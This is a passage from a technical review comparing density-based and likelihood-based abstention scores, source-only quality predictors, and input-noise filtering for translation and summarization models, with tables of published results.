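The same reasoning explains the gains. A filter that does not separate good translations from bad ones within each group helps if it removes a larger share of the worse group, and harms if it removes a larger share of the better one. For Spanish and Portuguese, the change in the mix alone accounts for about 8.6 of the 9.1 points. In the Spanish medical row, discarding 96 percent of the new text gained only a tenth of a point because that text was as well translated as the rest. The German parliamentary translations were worse than the news translations, so removing them would have helped, but the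 filter removed a smaller share of them than of the familiar sentences.

Even with a stricter definition of "unfamiliar", with the threshold set to pass 99 percent of in-domain sentences, the Mahalanobis filter lowered BLEU by an average of 0.7 points across the domain shifts.

Filtering by the output's likelihood, which Darrin and colleagues treat as equivalent to perplexity, worked better than filtering by Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over all the shifts, the likelihood filter raised BLEU by 7.2 points while removing 25.5 percent of the sentences, compared with 2.2 points and 33.5 percent for the Mahalanobis filter. On in-domain sentences alone, the likelihood filter raised BLEU by 4.4 points. The Mahalanobis filter removed a fifth of these sentences without raising BLEU, so it did no better than random removal.

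Darrin and colleagues propose detectors called RainProof, which use only the model's output probabilities. One type measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and averages this distance over the output. The two detectors of this type each raised BLEU by 6.7 points, slightly less than plain likelihood. The comparison isn't quite fair to RainProof, because the team made the likelihood filter a strong baseline by giving it a translation model with extra fine-tuning.

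They also warn that filtering by likelihood tends to discard new sentences that the model handles well. Their filtering results suggest otherwise. The out-of-domain sentences that passed the likelihood filter averaged 35.0 BLEU, up from 30.8.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the harm. First, medical leaflets are full of stock phrases that are easy to match word for word, so a BLEU of 52 on leaflets and 34 on news may not reflect an equally large difference in usefulness. Second, the Helsinki models belong to a project that trains on OPUS, which contains the medical and parliamentary texts, so the model may well have been trained on similar leaflets. If so, the leaflets differed from the sample Darrin and colleagues used to fit the Gaussian, but not from the model's training data. The German medical result would then be a warning about the choice of fitting data, because a density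 score measures distance from the texts used to fit the Gaussian, which may not be the texts the model learned from.

### The two studies side by side

| | Ren and colleagues | Darrin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | PEGASUS summarizer, English-French translator | Helsinki translators |
| Main density score | RMD, input and output | MD, input only |
| Abstention rule | Every rate, by rank | One threshold that passes 80% of in-domain text |
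| Test data | 4 or 10 datasets pooled | One familiar and one new set at a time |
| Quality measure | Human ratings, ROUGE-1, BLEURT | Mainly BLEU |
| Density against perplexity or likelihood | Better for summaries, slightly worse for translations | Much worse |

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions. Plain input MD, the only density score both teams tested, did badly in both translation experiments. Its area is the lowest that Ren and colleagues report for translation. Their favorable results depend on subtracting a background, which the other team didn't try.

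A background correction probably would not have kept the German medical text from being removed. In the English-French experiment, input RMD usually ranked medical sentences as less familiar than held-out ones, although the model translated them almost as well. A correction that makes the detector better at spotting medical text would remove more of it.

The mix of texts explains much of the rest. In the pools that Ren and colleagues used, most texts with high density scores also had poor outputs, and the big exception, legal text, happened to look familiar. Darrin and colleagues included shifts where unfamiliar text was at least as easy as familiar text. An operator can't tell which situation applies without grading some outputs.

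Neither study settles whether output density would avoid this problem. Output density depends partly on the generated text, so a good translation of an unfamiliar leaflet could in principle get a low score. But in the English-French test, output RMD flagged the medical sentences about as strongly as input RMD did, which isn't encouraging.

### Abstention since 2023

Later research on abstention has mostly stopped using density. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* tested Stable LM 2 12B on two translation datasets, with quality measured by COMET. The rejection ratios were 0.03 and 0.08 for RMD, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 for perplexity. The gap was narrower on XSum, with quality measured by word overlap, where RMD had a ratio of 0.11 and perplexity 0.20.

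The token-level method that Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced in 2025 also combines the two signals. Besides using a regression alone, they tried a hybrid score that merges the regression's prediction with the probability of the whole answer, and they tuned the merging on a separate set of graded examples. Like the 2022 regression, the method needs examples of good and bad outputs first.

Other work starts from the probabilities alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) generates several outputs for each input and combines the model's confidence with how much the outputs agree. It tests this method on French-English and German-English translation and on XSum. Generating several outputs adds computation, which density scores were meant to avoid.

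Some recent papers question whether withholding the whole text is the right response. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes replacing doubtful details with vaguer statements, and argues that uncertainty methods developed for short outputs, such as translations and summaries, don't transfer well to long ones. *LEMON* (2026) defines selective generation token by token, so a monitor can stop the model mid-answer. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a translation system that uses fixed rules to decide when to retry or switch models. The paper names a learned policy for accepting, retrying or abstaining as the natural comparison, but doesn't train one.

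### Scoring the input and output together

Ren and colleagues fit separate Gaussians to inputs and outputs, so their scores can't register whether an output suits its input, except through whatever the decoder's states carry over from the source. A joint Gaussian can. Take one number from the input embedding and one from the output embedding, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that they usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. The joint distance is

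$$\frac{z^2 - 1.6\,zw + w^2}{0.36}.$$

The joint distance is 2.5 for a pair at (1.5, 1.5) and 22.5 for a pair at (1.5, −1.5). Separate scores would be 2.25 for all four numbers, so they would not distinguish the pairs. Only the joint distance would flag a mismatch such as an ordinary court report paired with an ordinary football summary.

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) builds a detector of this kind for chat models. The detector embeds the prompt and the response with LLaMA 3 and joins the two vectors. It compares two Gaussians, one fitted to examples of an unwanted category, such as requests the model can't answer, and one fitted to other examples. The language model writes the examples itself, 200 of each kind. A full covariance matrix for the joined vectors would have over 8 million entries, too many to estimate from 200 examples. Tint therefore keeps only the variance of each number and the covariance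 between matching positions in the prompt and response vectors.

The detector can also work during generation. It updates the comparison after each new token and stops when the probability of the unwanted category passes 99 percent or drops below 1 percent. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it lets the response through.

On prompts that need tools the model lacks, such as a question about the current weather in Berlin, PROOD reached an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.962 for COOD, a detector that uses only the prompt. On harmful requests disguised with junk text, the figures were 0.979 and 0.821. Tint suggests that the response helps because it doesn't contain the junk. That is plausible, but COOD also scores its vectors differently. None of the four variants that Tint compares drops the prompt or the response, so the benefit of joining the two hasn't been measured.

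These tests sort prompts into categories rather than grade translations or summaries, so they don't show whether a joint score would help a system abstain from bad ones. The matching-position shortcut also wouldn't transfer directly to a summarizer. LLaMA 3 produces both of Tint's vectors, so position 7 means the same thing in each, but a summarizer's encoder and decoder states have no such correspondence. A joint Gaussian over those states would need the full covariance or some learned alignment.

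There appears to be no public account of a deployed translator or summarizer that abstains based on density scores. *Trust the Typical* (2026) comes closest. It builds a safety filter for chat models into vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The filter checks the text repeatedly during generation and adds less than 6 percent to the running time, so the slowdown is unlikely to be why such checks aren't used.

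## Predicting quality from the encoder and repairing the input

Within a single dataset, input density is almost unrelated to output quality. Either the encoder's states contain little information about how good the output will be, or they contain information that a distance from a Gaussian doesn't capture. Training a predictor on the same states can show which explanation is right.

*Who Needs Decoders?* (Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues, 2023) introduces a predictor called a non-autoregressive proxy. It takes the source as input and, without running the decoder, returns one number, an estimate of a property of the output that the full model would have produced.

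### Training the proxy

To create the training data, T5 Large translated 206,112 English sentences from transcribed talks into German. BERTScore then measured how similar each translation was to a human reference, using vectors from a pretrained language model. The proxy learns to predict that score from the English sentence alone.

The predictor uses T5's encoder, which stays frozen during training. A pooling step combines the token states into one vector, either by averaging them or by using an attention layer that learns how much weight to give each token. A small three-layer network then predicts quality from this vector.

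Training rewards the proxy for putting sentences in the right order, not for predicting exact scores. The loss is a smooth version of the Spearman rank correlation, which for $n$ sentences without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i}(r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $r_i$ is a sentence's true rank and $\hat r_i$ its predicted rank. If a proxy ranks four sentences correctly except for swapping the middle two, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

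The same design works with other targets. For speech recognition, Fathullah and colleagues used the word error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. To detect new domains, they used the disagreement among three T5 models that read the reference translation.

### Accuracy without an output

The table compares the proxy with two warning scores from T5 Large's decoder: the probability of the output ("confidence") and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs. Each figure is a Spearman correlation with BERTScore, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 over three runs.

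| Test set | Confidence | Entropy | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, 2017 (in-domain) | 0.166 | 0.416 | 0.456 |
| Talks, 2016 (in-domain) | 0.116 | 0.373 | 0.381 |
| News, 2019 | 0.329 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| News, 2020 | 0.342 | 0.383 | 0.393 |
| Medical, development set | 0.414 | 0.455 | 0.448 |
| Medical, test set | 0.429 | 0.461 | 0.452 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.413 | 0.420 |

Fathullah and colleagues conclude that the proxy predicts quality better than confidence and entropy. It clearly beats confidence, but its average lead over entropy is only 0.007, so those two are practically tied. Even a tie is impressive, because the proxy takes no translation as input.

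A Spearman correlation of 0.42 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.29 if both quantities follow a bell curve. In Ren and colleagues' English-French experiment, the tau for input RMD averaged only 0.07 within datasets. The models, texts and quality metrics differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest the source side holds much more information about quality than input density captures.

Distance from the training mean can fail to distinguish easy sentences from hard ones. Suppose, in one dimension, that easy sentences lie at −2, hard ones at +2, and the training data have mean 0 and variance 1. Both kinds have an MD of 4, so MD can't separate them, but a trained predictor can, by learning that quality falls as the coordinate increases.

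Even a trained predictor can miss information in the encoder's output. When Fathullah and colleagues trained different small networks to detect new domains from the same frozen encoder's output, the average AUROC ranged from 0.463 to 0.723. The best network contained a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

The useful information is also available from encoders other than the translator's own. XLM-RoBERTa Large, a separate multilingual encoder, also reached 0.723 on that detection task. A proxy built on the much smaller encoder of T5 Small predicted T5 Large's BERTScores with an average correlation of 0.392. Much of the information the proxy uses is therefore probably about a sentence's general difficulty, which any good encoder can detect.

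In speech recognition, the proxy's advantage over entropy was much larger on clean recordings than on harder ones. Fathullah and colleagues used Whisper Large-v2, an encoder-decoder from OpenAI, on recordings of people reading books aloud. On the clean test set, the proxy's Pearson correlation with word error rate was 0.472, against 0.168 for entropy. On the harder set, the correlations were 0.615 for the proxy and 0.601 for entropy. With plain averaging instead of attention, the proxy's correlation was only 0.339 on the clean set and 0.438 on the harder one. Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, so a plain average includes the padding, which attention can learn to ignore.

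The proxy that imitated the three-model ensemble also detected new domains better than the ensemble did, with an average AUROC of 0.723 against 0.614 for the ensemble's disagreement score. Fathullah and colleagues suggest that the ensemble does worse because it scores its own generated translations, while the proxy learned from scores on reference translations. On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the proxy was barely better than chance, at 0.547. An extra training term, meant to remove the influence of ambiguity in the task, raised the Kyoto AUROC to 0.765 but lowered the AUROC on Reddit comments from 0.714 to 0.573. The experiments did not include a density score, so they don't show whether the proxy is a better domain detector than input RMD.

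### What skipping the decoder saves

T5 Large took 826.6 seconds to translate the 8,079 test sentences from the 2017 talks, keeping 12 candidate translations at each step. The proxy scored the same sentences in 17.9 seconds, 46 times as fast. Keeping only one candidate cut the translation time to 313.7 seconds, but the proxy was still about 18 times as fast. Taking the states from the encoder's 15th layer instead of its 24th cut the proxy's time to 9.9 seconds and barely changed its ability to detect new domains.

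A system that abstains before decoding saves less than these ratios suggest, because it still has to decode every sentence it accepts. If it uses the translator's own encoder and rejects a share $r$ of the sentences, the total time in seconds is about

$$17.9 + (1-r)\times 808.7.$$

Rejecting 20 percent reduces the time from 827 to 665 seconds. Abstaining by entropy, which requires decoding, saves nothing.

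A system can also send difficult inputs to a larger model instead of abstaining. Fathullah and colleagues used a proxy to divide recordings between Whisper Small and Whisper Large-v2. At the same speed as Whisper Medium, the combination had a word error rate of 5.57 percent, compared with 6.26 percent for Whisper Medium. Dividing the recordings by entropy gave 6.09 percent.

When a proxy chooses which sentences to send to a large translator instead of a small one, predicting the gain in quality can work better than predicting the small translator's quality. Suppose the small translator scores 0.70 on one sentence and 0.50 on another, while the large one scores 0.90 and 0.40. Sending only the second sentence, which is harder for the small translator, to the large one gives an average of 0.55. Sending only the first, which gains more, gives 0.70. In the translation tests, a proxy trained to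 predict this gain worked best.

### The cost of training targets

Unlike a density score, which needs no quality labels, the proxy needs a target for every training sentence. BERTScore can provide these targets without human raters, but it requires reference translations and a full decoding of the training set. At the speed measured on the test set, decoding 206,112 sentences would take about six hours on one graphics processor.

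A trained predictor also learns the biases of the score it is trained to predict. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested two source-only predictors on more than 6,000 English sentences translated into French by nine systems, four of them encoder-decoders. The predictors' tau was between 0.30 and 0.46 with COMET, but only 0.05 to 0.16 in absolute value with the amount of editing needed to reach the final human-corrected text.

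Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the predictors and COMET agree partly because they share an architecture and probably some training data. They also suspect that COMET associates long sentences with bad translations, since length correlated with COMET but hardly at all with editing. The editing measure is also biased, toward whichever translation the editors started from. BERTScore could have similar biases, and Fathullah and colleagues don't report a correlation for sentence length alone, so some of the proxy's success may come from length.

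Human ratings confirm that the source contains information about quality, but length accounts for a lot of it. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) tested Sentinel-src-24, a source-only predictor trained on human ratings, on translations from a 2024 competition. Its average tau was 0.182, against 0.121 for text length. A score equal to each source's average human rating across all systems and languages would have reached 0.224, the ceiling for a predictor that gives each source a single score. XCOMET, a metric that uses the translation, reached 0.221. With ratings from a more detailed procedure for marking errors, Sentinel-src-24 reached 0.246 and length reached 0.222, while the ceiling was 0.404.

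### Trained predictors under shift

The proxy trained on talks still worked well on news and medical text, where its correlations with BERTScore were between 0.39 and 0.45. When Fathullah and colleagues removed the sentences with the lowest predicted quality from an out-of-domain set, the average quality of the rest rose, whereas removing sentences by entropy did not raise it steadily. But these domain shifts were mild. T5 Large's average BERTScore was 0.686 on the 2017 talks, between 0.659 and 0.699 on news, and above 0.70 on medical text. The tests don't show how the proxy would perform where the translator starts to fail.

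A predictor can also learn from density scores instead of raw hidden states. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) trained a token-level regression on such scores in decoder-only models. It scores generated tokens, so the model must decode first, but it adds only about 8 percent to the running time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its rejection ratio was 0.816 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.405 for the answer's probability alone. When the regression's training data came only from other datasets, the ratio fell to 0.681. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 for probability. SAPLMA, a predictor trained on raw hidden states, dropped further on MMLU under the same change, from 0.481 to −0.097. Density features may therefore transfer better than raw states, though nobody appears to have made that comparison with an encoder's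 states.

In decoder-only models, the hidden states at the end of the prompt can be used in place of encoder states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests from the hidden state at the last prompt token, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate from the prompt how widely the possible answers will vary in meaning, and uses the estimate to warn of false answers.

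### Finding noise in an article

An input score can also help fix a bad output if it identifies the part of the source that caused the problem. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, using PEGASUS models of three sizes fine-tuned on XSum, CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum or Reddit TIFU. They inserted noise between the sentences of each text: lines of Python code, emojis, web addresses or random sentences from web pages. In the main tests, noise made up half of the tokens in the noisy input.

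ROUGE-1 fell by up to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Larger models were not reliably more robust. With random sentences added to chats, the largest SAMSum model's score fell from 53.5 to 42.2.

Some of the summaries were unrelated to the article. When Krishna and colleagues added code to the XSum validation articles, the medium-sized model produced a single period as its summary 145 times, compared with once before. It produced "All images are copyrighted." 62 times, compared with 7. That sentence was the reference summary for 39 training articles, so the copyright notices that Ren and colleagues found probably came from the training data too. Krishna and colleagues suggest that noise may cause a model to produce common training summaries regardless of the source.

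They tried three ways to locate the noise with input RMD. One is to remove a sentence and rescore the document, as Ren and colleagues did. If $S(x)$ is the document's RMD and $x_{-k}$ is the document without sentence $k$, that sentence's score is

$$S(x) - S(x_{-k}),$$

which is positive if removing the sentence makes the document look more familiar. Another does the same with single tokens. The third encodes the whole document once, averages the token states within each sentence, and compares each average with Gaussians fitted to sentences from the training data and from C4. It is the cheapest, since the others need a new encoder pass for every sentence or token they remove.

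The table gives the AUROC for separating noise tokens from original ones, averaged over the four datasets. The last row is a baseline that measures how improbable each sentence is under GPT-2, a separate language model.

| Method | Code | Emojis | Random sentences | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one token | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.736 | 0.854 |
| Remove one sentence | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.957 |
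| Score each sentence | 0.894 | 0.827 | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| GPT-2 | 0.782 | 0.553 | 0.812 | 0.624 |

Both sentence-level methods beat GPT-2 on every type of noise, without training on noisy examples. The random sentences and web addresses came from C4, which also supplied the data for the background Gaussian, so those two tests may favor RMD. The code and emojis came from elsewhere, and the sentence-level methods still scored between 0.827 and 0.894 on them.

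### Removing it and summarizing again

Krishna and colleagues used the third method to repair the documents. They deleted every sentence that scored above the 99th percentile of sentences from clean documents, then ran the summarizer again. In one example, random web addresses appeared in a BBC report on falling industrial output. The summary read only "some of the highlights from the latest economic data for the UK". After filtering, the summary correctly stated that activity had shrunk in February.

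The table gives results for the medium-sized models before and after filtering. Each figure is the average of three versions of ROUGE. ROUGE is a poor way to compare results across datasets, but these comparisons use the same articles and references.

| Noise | XSum (clean: 35.2) | CNN/DailyMail (33.1) | SAMSum (39.7) | Reddit TIFU (17.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 27.6 → 32.0 | 26.3 → 25.4 | 37.0 → 38.9 | 12.2 → 14.6 |
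| Emojis | 30.0 → 34.5 | 32.5 → 32.7 | 39.2 → 39.0 | 13.3 → 14.4 |
| Random sentences | 26.3 → 32.3 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 32.0 → 37.5 | 14.2 → 16.6 |
| Web addresses | 26.9 → 34.0 | 30.7 → 31.3 | 36.9 → 39.5 | 15.7 → 16.2 |

Averaged over the three model sizes, filtering recovered more than half of the lost quality in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and noise. It worked best on XSum and SAMSum. On CNN/DailyMail articles with added code, it made the small and medium models' summaries worse.

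Deleting useful sentences seems to do more harm than leaving some noise in. Summary quality usually fell when less than about 70 percent of the deleted material was noise, even if the filter had caught nearly all the noise. A threshold of zero sometimes deleted too much. The 99th percentile worked best of the six rules Krishna and colleagues tried, but if sentence scores were independent, a clean article of 20 sentences would still have an 18 percent chance of losing at least one.

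The encoder has to run again after the deletion because attention mixes noise into the states of the original tokens, which raises those tokens' density scores. When Krishna and colleagues deleted only the noise tokens' states and gave the decoder the rest, quality improved on XSum and SAMSum, did not improve on CNN/DailyMail, and fell further on Reddit posts with web addresses or random sentences.

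These experiments used large amounts of artificial noise, one family of models and a single run of each test. Krishna and colleagues also left out longer documents, including about three quarters of the CNN/DailyMail test set, to keep the noisy versions within the length limit. The results show that RMD can find and remove severe contamination, but not how well it would clean ordinary web pages.

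The output score can't guide this kind of repair directly. It might well flag a summary consisting of a single period, but the unusual states belong to the summary's tokens, and deleting those tokens leaves the article as noisy as before. To trace the problem to the article, a system could remove each sentence in turn, generate a new summary and recompute the output score, which would take 20 extra generations for a 20-sentence article. Keeping the old summary and rerunning the decoder over it with each shortened article would be faster, but this would only measure whether each deletion makes the bad summary look more normal, rather than whether it would lead to a better summary.
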